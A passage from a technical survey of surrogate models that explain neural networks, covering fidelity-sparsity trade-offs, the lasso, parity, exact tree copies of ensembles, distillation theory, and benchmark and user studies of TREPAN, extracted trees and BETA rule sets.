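| 2 | $3x_1+2x_2$ | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| 3 | $3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ | 14/15 = 0.93 |

No linear surrogate recovers the last 1/15 of the variance, however many queries the analyst makes, because that part comes from the product. The resulting error is small on average but can be large at particular inputs. At $x_1=x_2=2$ and $x_3=0$, the network outputs 14 and the three-term surrogate outputs 10. That error of 4 is larger than the standard deviation of the network's output, which is about 3.9.

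The frontier also depends on what counts as a term. If the analyst allows products, $3x_1+2x_2+x_1x_2$ has an R² of 14/15, the same as $3x_1+2x_2+x_3$. The first omits the feature $x_3$ and the second omits the interaction $x_1x_2$, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them. If the combined direction $3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ counts as one term, a single term also reaches 14/15, though it mixes three features.

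The frontier also depends on the type of surrogate. Suppose each input is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. A tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ has four leaves and an R² of 14/15, and a tree with eight leaves matches the network exactly.

### Correlated inputs and the lasso

When inputs are correlated, we can no longer give each feature its own share of the R². For example, if the two inputs of the simpler network $3x_1+2x_2$ have correlation ρ, the variance of its output is $13+12\rho$. The best surrogate that uses only $x_1$ has a coefficient of $3+2\rho$ instead of 3, because $x_1$ also predicts part of $x_2$. Likewise, the best one that uses only $x_2$ has a coefficient of $2+3\rho$.

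| Correlation | R² with $x_1$ alone | R² with $x_2$ alone | Coefficient of $x_2$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 4.4 |
| −0.8 | 0.58 | 0.05 | −0.4 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the two scores add up to 1.79, so we can't meaningfully assign a share of the fidelity to $x_2$. With a correlation of −0.8, they add up to only 0.62, although the two features together reproduce the network perfectly. The sign in the bottom row is a more serious problem, because the network's output rises with $x_2$ but the best one-term surrogate in $x_2$ has a negative coefficient.

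Correlation also makes the best subset of features hard to find. When inputs are independent, the analyst can keep the features with the largest coefficients, but when they are correlated, the analyst may have to compare whole subsets, and forty features have 658,008 subsets of size five. Best-subset selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

Many analysts use the lasso instead. The lasso is a linear fit that minimises

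$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]+\lambda\sum_j|b_j|.$$

The L1 penalty pushes some coefficients to exactly zero, and the problem is convex, so computers can solve it quickly even with many features. But the penalty depends on the total absolute size of the coefficients rather than on how many are nonzero.

In the worked example, a λ of 1.5 gives the surrogate $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$. It uses the right two features, but the penalty has shrunk their coefficients, so the R² is 0.57 instead of 0.87. The analyst can correct this by refitting the two features without the penalty.

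Refitting doesn't help if the lasso chooses the wrong features. Suppose the network computes $x_1+x_2$ and ignores a third feature, $x_3$, which is a noisy copy of that sum (with noise variance 0.5) rescaled to variance 1. On its own, $x_3$ has an R² of 0.80, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ have 0.50 each. The best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, with an R² of 1. But as λ falls, the lasso first selects $x_3$ alone and then, below about 0.54, all three features. No value of λ gives just $x_1$ and $x_2$, even with unlimited data, because one unit of weight on $x_3$ can replace about 1.26 units spread over the other two, so the penalty always favors keeping some weight on $x_3$.

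A greedy search that adds one feature at a time fails here too. It picks $x_3$ first, then $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the resulting pair has an R² of 0.83.

According to Vidal and Ferry, exact solvers can now find the best subset for problems with hundreds to a few thousand features, with significant gains in accuracy over the lasso. They also describe a 2026 method that uses graphics processors to handle up to 100,000 features. An analyst with forty features therefore has little reason to use the lasso's subset instead of the best one.

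### A network that no small tree can imitate

In the examples so far, a small surrogate captures most of what the network does, but that isn't always possible. Suppose a network computes a function called parity, which takes ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are "yes". Suppose also that all 1,024 input patterns are equally likely.

If a path in the tree tests at most nine of the ten bits, at least one bit is still free at its leaf, and flipping that bit flips the parity. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore come in pairs, one odd and one even, and the leaf's prediction is right for exactly half of them. So any tree that tests at most nine bits on every path agrees with the network on exactly 50% of inputs, the same as a constant prediction. A perfect copy has to test all ten bits on every path, which takes 1,024 leaves. An analyst who tries trees of depth three,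 four and five gets a true agreement of 50% each time, with no sign that a deeper tree would help.

There are surrogates in between, but they are no use to a reader. A tree can test one bit, match the network perfectly on one side with 512 leaves, and give the same answer for every input on the other side with a single leaf. It has 513 leaves and agrees with the network 75% of the time.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use the same property to prove that good sparse explanations are hard to compute. They replace an input with the parity of k + 1 new bits, so an explanation limited to k features contains no information about that input.

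Still, computing parity only requires counting the yeses and checking whether the number is odd, which a very short program can do. Parity is therefore simple by Rao's measure, even though it is as complicated as a function of ten bits can be when measured by the number of leaves. Vidal and Ferry point out that decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge again, express such patterns compactly. A diagram for ten-bit parity only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs 19 tests. If fidelity stays low as a surrogate grows, it may be better to try another type of surrogate than to keep adding leaves.

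Milder versions of parity are common, although a network trained on loan records probably doesn't compute the parity of ten bits. In the worked example, the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the parity of two bits when each is −1 or 1, so no linear surrogate can recover any of it.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

An analyst who can't accept a larger surrogate or lower fidelity can still restrict the surrogate to fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the extent of the region where a surrogate has to imitate the network, and argue that reducing coverage allows better combinations of complexity and fidelity.

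The worked example shows why this can help. Among inputs with $x_2=1$, the network computes $4x_1+x_3+2$, which is linear. A single term in $x_1$ has an R² of 16/17, or 0.94, compared with 0.60 over all inputs. Among inputs with $x_2=-1$, the network computes $2x_1+x_3-2$, and a single term has an R² of 0.80. Both regions have a better frontier than the whole space, but the coefficient of $x_1$ is 4 in one and 2 in the other, so neither explanation is safe to use outside its own region.

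Poyiadzi and colleagues found similar changes when they varied the radius of a sphere around one input. When they fitted logistic regressions to a neural network on the two-moons problem, the first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest region and negative in the smaller ones. On diabetes records, they fitted logistic regressions with a lasso penalty. As the radius shrank, accuracy against the original model generally rose at a given penalty, and at strong penalties the surrogates used fewer features. These trends come from plots for a few small datasets, and every region was centred on a single input.

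Shrinking the region doesn't necessarily improve the frontier between sparsity and fidelity. The best surrogate's worst error can't increase, since the old surrogate is still available and has fewer inputs on which to fail, but the average error can increase. For example, if the bank's network uses a simple income threshold for employees and something like parity for the self-employed, a surrogate for the self-employed alone will have lower fidelity than one for everybody.

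Rao's bounds suggest how small a region may have to be. For functions whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate, the complexity needed for a given tolerance grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Roughly, an analyst who knows nothing else about the function has to describe it cell by cell. If the tolerance requires cutting each feature's range into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells and forty give 10⁴⁰. That is a worst case, and a network that depends mainly on five of its forty features is much easier to imitate.

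With three quantities in play, the analyst has to decide which ones to fix. Poyiadzi and colleagues give three examples:

- fix the region, allow at most k non-zero coefficients, and maximise fidelity
- require fidelity above some percentage, and study how coverage trades off against complexity
- allow at most k non-zero coefficients, and study how coverage trades off against fidelity

A quantity should be a constraint when someone has a firm requirement for it. The bank's explanation card may have room for only three conditions, an auditor may reject anything below 95% agreement, or the explanation may have to cover all first-time borrowers. A penalty makes more sense when the analyst would trade some of one quantity for enough of another, as with the earlier penalty of half a percentage point of agreement per leaf.

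Penalizing each rule and capping the number of rules don't always lead to the same surrogate. Suppose the best rule sets with one, two and three rules agree with the network 80%, 81% and 95% of the time. Any penalty per rule low enough to justify the second rule also justifies the third, so no penalty produces the two-rule set. An analyst who wants two rules has to cap the number at two.

### Surrogates that match everywhere

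An analyst can also require perfect fidelity and ask how small the surrogate can be. The best results on this question are for tree ensembles (collections of trees that vote), not neural networks. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) looks for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as an ensemble on every possible input.

Their method relies on the fact that an ensemble contains a finite number of thresholds. These thresholds cut the feature space into boxes, and the ensemble's vote is constant inside each box. Let Φ(A) be the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a region A made of such boxes. If every box in A has the same vote, Φ(A) is 0. Otherwise,

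$$\Phi(A)=\min_{\text{splits of }A}\Bigl(1+\max\{\Phi(A_{\text{left}}),\,\Phi(A_{\text{right}})\}\Bigr).$$

The algorithm solves each region once and stores the answer. It uses bounds to skip splits that can't improve the result. A variant minimises the number of leaves instead of the depth.

Vidal and colleagues ran this on random forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten training runs.

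| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

The size of an exact copy relative to the original forest varies widely. For the pulsar data, the smallest exact tree has about a quarter as many leaves as the forest, while for breast cancer it has nearly fifteen times as many. Even the 39 leaves for the credit data are a lot to read, and the original forests were small.

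The last column shows that most of an exact copy's leaves can come from regions with no training data. Vidal and colleagues pruned every split that had no training cases on one side. Such splits often concern impossible inputs, like a pregnant man. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, because each case still reaches the same leaf, but it may disagree elsewhere. Across the six datasets, pruning cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while average test accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803.

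Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so the pruned tree and the forest must disagree on at least 0.7% of the test cases, and possibly more.

Finding the smallest tree that exactly matches an ensemble is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. The same proof shows that even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. By contrast, Vidal and Ferry note that two single trees can be checked against each other in polynomial time by comparing their leaves. Neural networks are even harder to match, and Vidal and colleagues describe exact imitation of them as typically unachievable.

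Vidal and Ferry call exact copies "faithful" surrogates, meaning only that their outputs are identical to the original's. They also describe compromises from recent work on shrinking ensembles. One method guarantees identical predictions only in a region that contains a chosen share of the data, and another also leaves out inputs on which the original ensemble's predictions are uncertain. These methods can use a solver to find a counterexample (an input on which the two models' predictions differ), add it to the list of inputs that the smaller model has to match, and repeat until the solver can't find another. An analyst could try the same loop on a neural network, but would get a guarantee only if the solver could prove that no counterexamples were left.

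### How many queries, and how much searching

Even when a good small surrogate exists, the analyst still has to find it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, adapts a standard framework from learning theory to this problem. It involves a source class $\mathcal{F}$, such as neural networks, a target class $\mathcal{G}$, such as small trees, and an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The algorithm receives n random inputs and the complete source model f, including its weights, and has to return some g in $\mathcal{G}$. It succeeds at level (ε, δ) if, for every f in $\mathcal{F}$ and every distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

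$$\Pr\Bigl[\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The outer probability is over the random inputs that the algorithm receives. Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must, at least 99% of the time, produce a surrogate that agrees with the network on at least 95% of inputs.

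Boix-Adserà proves that, for countable input spaces, ln(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough if the target class contains arbitrarily good copies of every source model. In this example, that is only 93 inputs, however large the two classes are. The proof does not cover computing time.

Small surrogates rarely meet that condition. Boix-Adserà defines an agnostic version for them, in which g only has to come within ε of the best surrogate in the class. The general guarantee no longer holds in this version, because for some pairs of classes the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

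Those pairs are artificial, and a class as small as depth-three trees needs only a manageable number of queries. With forty yes-or-no features, there are at most 40⁷ × 2⁸ such trees, or about 4 × 10¹³. By a standard bound for finite classes, if we choose the tree that agrees best with the network on about 30,000 queries, there is a 99% probability that its overall agreement is within five percentage points of the best depth-three tree's. A bank can run 30,000 applications through its network quickly.

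Finding the best tree is harder than collecting the queries. Bastani and colleagues prove that their extracted tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would build from unlimited samples, which isn't necessarily the best tree of its size. Boix-Adserà notes that recovering a tree from a network by queries alone is NP-hard in general, even when a small tree matches the network exactly.

Boix-Adserà gets around this by looking inside the network. The method assumes that the network implicitly computes a tree, and that its internal activations represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way. Let φ(x) be the list of activations of all the internal units on input x. Every path from the top of the tree corresponds to a set S of conditions, such as "high debt and missed payments". The assumption is that for each such path there is a weight vector $w_S$, no longer than a bound τ, such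 that

$$w_S\cdot\varphi(x)=\text{AND}_S(x)\quad\text{for all }x,$$

where $\text{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 if x meets all the conditions and 0 otherwise. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that trained networks encode meaningful features as linear functions of their activations.

The algorithm then works in two phases. In the first, it tests each single condition with a linear probe, which fits a linear function of the activations to that condition. If the probe succeeds, the algorithm combines the condition with every possible second condition, probes these pairs, and continues down to the required depth. Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of combinations can pass with short weight vectors, which keeps the search small. In the second phase, the algorithm assembles the combinations that passed into the tree that agrees best with the network. The running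 time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and τ, among other quantities. For arbitrary input distributions, it also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, trained a five-layer network on each, and tried to recover the tree from the network. For trees of depth four, the algorithm recovered all five trees perfectly when it kept the best 200 combinations at each level. For depth five, it had to keep 1,000, and it recovered four trees perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs. That took about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of what an exhaustive search would need. When it kept only ten combinations, agreement at depth five dropped to between 69% and 81%.

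These experiments show that the assumption can hold well enough for networks trained on data that a small tree generated, but not that it holds for a network trained on loan records. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks do learn functions that no small tree computes. The method also needs access to the activations, so an auditor who can only query the bank's network can't use it.

### Average fidelity and the case at hand

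If a loan officer tells an applicant that the network turned them down because of high debt and a short credit history, the applicant will reasonably assume that the network turns down most other people with those two features. A surrogate with high average fidelity doesn't guarantee that this is true. Koriche and colleagues work out how wrong the assumption can be for local explanations.

They encode every feature as −1 or 1 and let the network's output f range from −1 to 1. An explanation for an applicant x is a linear function w·z with at most k non-zero weights. It must also be anchored, meaning that it reproduces the network's output for that applicant exactly, so w·x = f(x). Other applicants z come from a distribution centred on x, in which each additional changed feature makes z less likely by a factor of $e^{-\sigma}$. A large σ keeps the comparison close to x, and σ = 0 makes all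 possible applicants equally likely. Koriche and colleagues then compare two errors:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac14(w\cdot z-f(z))^2\bigr],\qquad R=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac14(f(z)-f(x))^2\;\big|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\bigr].$$

F is the fidelity error, averaged over everyone. R, the relevance error, covers only the people whom the explanation can't tell apart from the applicant, and measures how differently the network treats them. They prove that

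$$R\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F.$$

The proof takes three steps. The surrogate outputs f(x) for everybody in the lookalike group, so R is the surrogate's error within that group. The group contributes R times its share of the distribution to F, so R is at most F divided by that share. The group includes everyone who has the same values as the applicant on the k features used, and these people make up at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the distribution.

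With five features, the multiplier is about 1.3 at σ = 3, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 4.8 at σ = 1. It is 32 at σ = 0, where all applicants are equally likely. If the fidelity error is 0.02, the relevance error is guaranteed to be below 0.04 at σ = 2, but only below 0.64 at σ = 0.

An example shows how weak the guarantee at σ = 0 is. Suppose the explanation gives five features weights of size 0.2, with signs that make it output 1 for anyone who shares all five with the applicant. Suppose also that it matches the network for everyone outside this group, but the network outputs −1 for everyone inside it except the applicant. The group makes up 1/32 of all possible applicants. If there are many other features, the fidelity error is about 0.03, but the relevance error is almost 1 because the explanation is wrong about nearly everyone to whom the applicant would apply it.

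The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. An explanation can have a low relevance error and a high fidelity error if it is right about the lookalikes and wrong about everyone else, so minimising the fidelity error can miss good explanations. Koriche and colleagues minimise it anyway because an analyst can estimate it by sampling, whereas finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is harder than a typical NP-hard problem. In their experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods, because its explanations don't have to be anchored, but it consistently had a higher relevance error.

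The lemma doesn't apply to a global surrogate, because a global surrogate isn't anchored to any one applicant. But one step of the proof still shows that the disagreement rate within a group is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of the inputs. If a tree disagrees with the network on 3% of all applicants, it could disagree on up to 60% of those in a leaf that holds 5% of all applicants.

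Averaged over applicants, the disagreement rate in an applicant's leaf equals the tree's overall disagreement rate, so at most one applicant in ten can be in a leaf where the tree disagrees with the network 30% of the time or more. Koriche and colleagues cite a related result by Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), who show that the path through a high-fidelity tree usually gives a relevant explanation for an applicant picked at random. This guarantee is an average over applicants, while the lemma for local explanations holds for each applicant.

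## Benchmark tests of decision trees and rules that imitate networks

Analysts can't predict from theory how well a small tree will imitate a particular network, so researchers train networks on public datasets, fit trees or rules to them, and count how often the two agree. Each score applies to one surrogate of a given size on a given sample of inputs. Another tree of the same size might do well even if the tested one scores low, and high agreement doesn't show that the tree and the network produce their outputs in the same way.

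### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) tested TREPAN, the method from Craven's thesis, on four datasets. Ordinary tree learners run out of data as the tree gets deeper. For example, one of the datasets describes 303 heart patients, of whom about 273 are available for training at a time. If every split divides them evenly, each of the eight nodes at the fourth level receives about 34 patients, and the learner has to use only those 34 to choose a feature and a threshold. TREPAN avoids this shortage by querying the network about invented patients, which gives it as many cases as it needs at every node.

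TREPAN uses the network as an oracle when it labels the training cases, chooses a split, and decides whether a node should become a leaf. At a node deep in the tree, the invented cases have to satisfy all the tests above it, such as "debts over 40% of income" and "at least one missed payment". TREPAN sets those features to values that pass the tests and fills in the rest at random. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, using frequency counts for categories and a smoothed curve for continuous values. This ignores correlations between features, so on the bank's data it would sometimes invent a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

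Many tree learners finish one branch before they start on the next. TREPAN instead keeps a queue of leaves and always expands the one with the highest value of

$$\text{priority}(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr),$$

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that reach this leaf and get the wrong answer there. A leaf that holds 40% of applicants with a fidelity of 95% has a priority of 0.02. A leaf that holds 10% with a fidelity of 60% has a priority of 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. If the analyst allows only a few splits, they go where the disagreement is greatest.

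Each test in the tree can be an m-of-n expression, which is true when at least m of n conditions hold. For example, the bank's tree might test whether at least two of "high debt", "missed payment" and "less than a year in the job" are true. To build such a test, TREPAN first finds the best single-feature split, using at least 1,000 real and invented cases. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either leaving m the same or raising it by one, and keeps the changes that separate the classes better. One m-of-n test can replace many branches, since "at least three of five" covers ten combinations of three conditions.

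TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when there is strong evidence that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. In these experiments, it kept querying the network until there was more than a 95% chance that one class made up at least 95% of those inputs. If every query returns the same class, about 59 queries are enough. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests, the number in a full tree of depth four.

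The benchmarks compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees from the true labels: C4.5, a standard learner, and ID2-of-3, which, like TREPAN, uses m-of-n tests. The networks had at most one layer of hidden units. All scores below come from held-out cases.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
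|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees had 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5 and 66 for ID2-of-3. Part of the difference arises because a single TREPAN test can combine several conditions. When each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's trees still had only 36, compared with 155 for C4.5. On the heart data, however, TREPAN's trees had slightly more conditions than C4.5's (20.8 against 17.5).

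The heart-disease row illustrates the error inequality. The network misclassified 15.5% of patients, and the tree's prediction differed from the network's for 5.9%, so the tree could misclassify at most 21.4%. Its accuracy was 81.8%, above the 78.6% minimum this implies.

The promoter row shows how different two models of similar accuracy can be. There are only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network is more accurate by 3 percentage points, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of cases and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases in total, which means the tree is right on about 60% of the network's mistakes. Someone who used this tree to learn where the network goes wrong would miss most of its errors. On the voting data, by the same calculation, the tree is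 right on 17% of the network's mistakes.

Craven and Shavlik don't report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks. On the voting data, the accuracies of the trees and the networks allow any agreement from 81.4% to 97.0%, so we can't tell how much of TREPAN's 95.9% agreement comes from fitting the network and how much any decent tree would have achieved.

### Why a tree fitted to a network can be more accurate

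TREPAN's trees beat C4.5's on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 10.8 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. They did so even though TREPAN learned from the networks' labels, some of which were wrong.

TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 may come from having more data, since it uses at least 1,000 cases to choose every split. The results fit this explanation, as the advantage was smallest on the protein-coding data, which has 20,000 examples, and largest on the heart data, which has 303.

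Another is that the network's labels are less noisy. Some borrowers with poor credit records repay their loans, and a tree trained on real outcomes may use up splits fitting these exceptions. A network that has learned the general pattern gives similar applicants similar labels, which are easier for a small tree to learn. The network's probabilities also carry more information than a yes-or-no label.

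Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, provide evidence that better labels can help without extra inputs. In a soft decision tree, each internal node i sends an input x to the right with probability

$$p_i(x)=\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, $w_i$ is a list of weights (a "filter") with one weight per input feature, and $b_i$ is a constant. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree's output is the set held by the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. The training program adjusts all the nodes together by gradient descent, as it would in a network, instead of choosing splits one at a time.

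On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth eight was 94.45% accurate when trained on the true labels and 96.76% accurate when trained on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. The network was 99.21% accurate, so the mixture closed about half of the gap between it and the tree. Accuracy also rose from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions from the game Connect Four and from 78.0% to 81.0% on a dataset of letters, although the networks that supplied the predictions for the letters were 95.9% accurate.

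Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity scores, but their accuracy figures limit what those scores could be. The MNIST tree must agree with its network on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test images, and the letter tree with its networks on between 76.9% and 85.1%. The trees were trained partly on the true labels, which discourages them from copying the networks' mistakes. This suits Frosst and Hinton's aim of using the tree itself for predictions.

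Soft trees aren't sparse. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each of the 255 internal nodes has 784 weights, and the path to a single decision involves more than 6,000 weights. This may be tolerable for images because a person can view a node's weights, called its filter, as a picture. One filter near the bottom of an MNIST tree responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games played mainly at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. A list of forty weights on loan features would be much harder to understand.

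### Sampling the right inputs at each node

TREPAN generates unrealistic cases because it draws every feature separately. The tree-extraction method of Bastani and colleagues reduces this problem by first fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. The mixture describes the data as a set of clusters, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters together can represent correlations. For example, one cluster might contain young applicants with short careers and another older applicants with long ones.

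The method then needs inputs that reach a particular node. The tests above the node can always be reduced to a lower limit $s_i$ and an upper limit $t_i$ for each feature i, either of which may be infinite. If cluster j has weight $\phi_j$, mean $\mu_{ji}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$, its weight inside the node is proportional to

$$\phi_j\prod_i\Pr\bigl[s_i\le Z_{ji}\le t_i\bigr],$$

where $Z_{ji}$ is a normally distributed value with the cluster's mean and standard deviation for feature i. The product is the probability that a random draw from the cluster satisfies the node's limits. The program picks a cluster according to these weights and then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits, so every input it generates reaches the node. An older method, Breiman and Shang's born-again trees from 1996, draws inputs from the whole distribution and throws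 away those that don't reach the node. If the splits are even, it discards 31 of every 32 draws five levels down. (It has little in common with the later method of nearly the same name that turns tree ensembles into exact single trees.)

To choose a split, the program maximises the gain

$$G(i,t)=H(f,C)-H(f,\,C\wedge x_i\le t)-H(f,\,C\wedge x_i>t),$$

$$H(f,C)=\Bigl(1-\sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Bigr)\Pr[C].$$

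C is the set of conditions that lead to the node. H is the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the network's labels are, multiplied by the share of inputs that reach the node. Suppose 20% of the bank's applicants reach a node and the network declines half of them. The Gini impurity is 0.5, so H is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If a split produces two equal groups, one with 90% declined and the other with 10%, each group has an H of 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018, so the gain is 0.1 − 2 × 0.018 = 0.064.

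The program expands the leaf with the highest gain, whereas TREPAN expands the leaf with the most disagreement. This matters for patterns like parity. Suppose that within one leaf the network declines applicants when exactly one of two equally common and unrelated conditions holds. No single split helps separate those applicants from the rest, so the gain is zero and the program does not expand the leaf. TREPAN would put the same leaf near the front of its queue, though its first split would use one of the two relevant conditions only by luck.

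The convergence theorem of Bastani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, can be stated exactly. Let $\hat T$ be the extracted tree, P the fitted mixture of Gaussians, and $T^*$ the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples from P. Then for any positive ε and δ, there is a number of samples per node for which

$$\Pr\Bigl[\Pr_{x\sim P}[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)]\ge 1-\varepsilon\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

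The network f doesn't appear in this formula, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how well the ideal greedy tree copies the network. If the network computes something close to parity, more samples would bring the analyst's tree closer to one that matches the network about half the time. The theorem also assumes that P has a bounded density and that no two splits are tied. It doesn't give the number of samples needed, and it concerns agreement on inputs drawn from P rather than on real inputs.

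The fidelity tests use held-out real data. The baseline is CART, a standard tree learner, fitted to the network's outputs on the original training inputs. Both trees imitate the network, so the comparison mainly shows what the extra invented inputs contribute. The wine row comes from a shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), which limits both trees to 31 nodes including leaves, or 15 splits.

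| Data behind the network | Cases | Fidelity score | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | 178 | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Fuel economy | 398 | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The extracted tree has the best result in every row, but most of the margins are small. The F1 margins range from 0.007 to 0.033, and the squared errors are 8% and 16% lower. The longer paper gives no spreads for its rows, so a single small gap is weak evidence. The consistency is stronger evidence, since the extracted tree also beat CART on every random forest and control policy in that paper's comparison.

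The extra samples seem to matter more for stability. Born-again trees were the older method in the stability test described earlier, with 25% matching tests against 67% for the newer method. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer method having more usable samples behind each split. The test used only one model, a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, so it is weak evidence about networks.

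### Whether people can read the result

All these papers measure readability by counting nodes, rules or conditions, but two of the groups also tested readers. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about the diabetes forest, including which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. The students used either a 31-node extracted tree or a rule list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. They answered more accurately with the tree, even though it was much larger (p = 0.02). The rule list's ordering caused particular trouble. When students had to notice that only the first three rules mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree.

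Three further questions were about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. For these, the extracted tree was compared with a decision set, which is an unordered collection of rules, and the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Neither the forest nor the controller was a neural network.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the correct answers about each surrogate were true of the original model. They could check four questions for the diabetes forest. The tree's answers were true of the forest for all four, and the rule list's for three. This is a tiny sample, but few user studies make this check, and without it a study can only show that people understand the surrogate.

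*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) studies rule sets with two levels. An outer condition selects a group, such as patients over fifty, and a few inner rules describe how the network labels people in that group. The paper's method, BETA, scores a rule set by how rarely it disagrees with the network, how few conditions it contains, how little its rules overlap and how many cases they cover. It also caps the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of the conditions. Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so BETA uses a local search that is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score.

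One test fitted BETA to a five-layer network that diagnoses depression from about 33,000 health records. With an average of ten conditions per rule, BETA's rules agreed with the network on about 85% of cases. The other methods needed at least twenty conditions per rule to match that. Ten conditions is still a lot for one rule, and the paper doesn't report whether the cases were held out.

In a study with 33 people, readers of BETA's rules answered 94.5% of questions correctly and took 160 seconds per question. Readers of ordinary decision sets scored 89.2% and took 231 seconds, and readers of ordered rule lists scored 83.7% and took 369 seconds. Another 11 people saw versions of BETA's rules built around the features in each question, and they scored 98.3% in 78 seconds. Both research groups found their own format at least as easy to read as its rivals, and both found that readers have trouble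 with ordered rule lists. The questions in this study tested understanding of the rules, so someone who perfectly understood a rule set that matches the network in 85% of cases would still be wrong about the network's diagnosis for roughly one person in seven.

The most persuasive evidence that extracted trees are useful is what people found in them. The diabetes tree classified patients over fifty with high cholesterol as low risk if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them about diabetes as well. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in both the forest and the data. Acting on the forest's predictions could have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it.

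In the workshop paper, ten networks trained on the wine data fell into two groups, five with an F1 of at least 0.955 and five with at most 0.741. The feature "chlorides" almost always appeared near the top of the trees extracted from the bad networks, but never near the top of those from the good ones.

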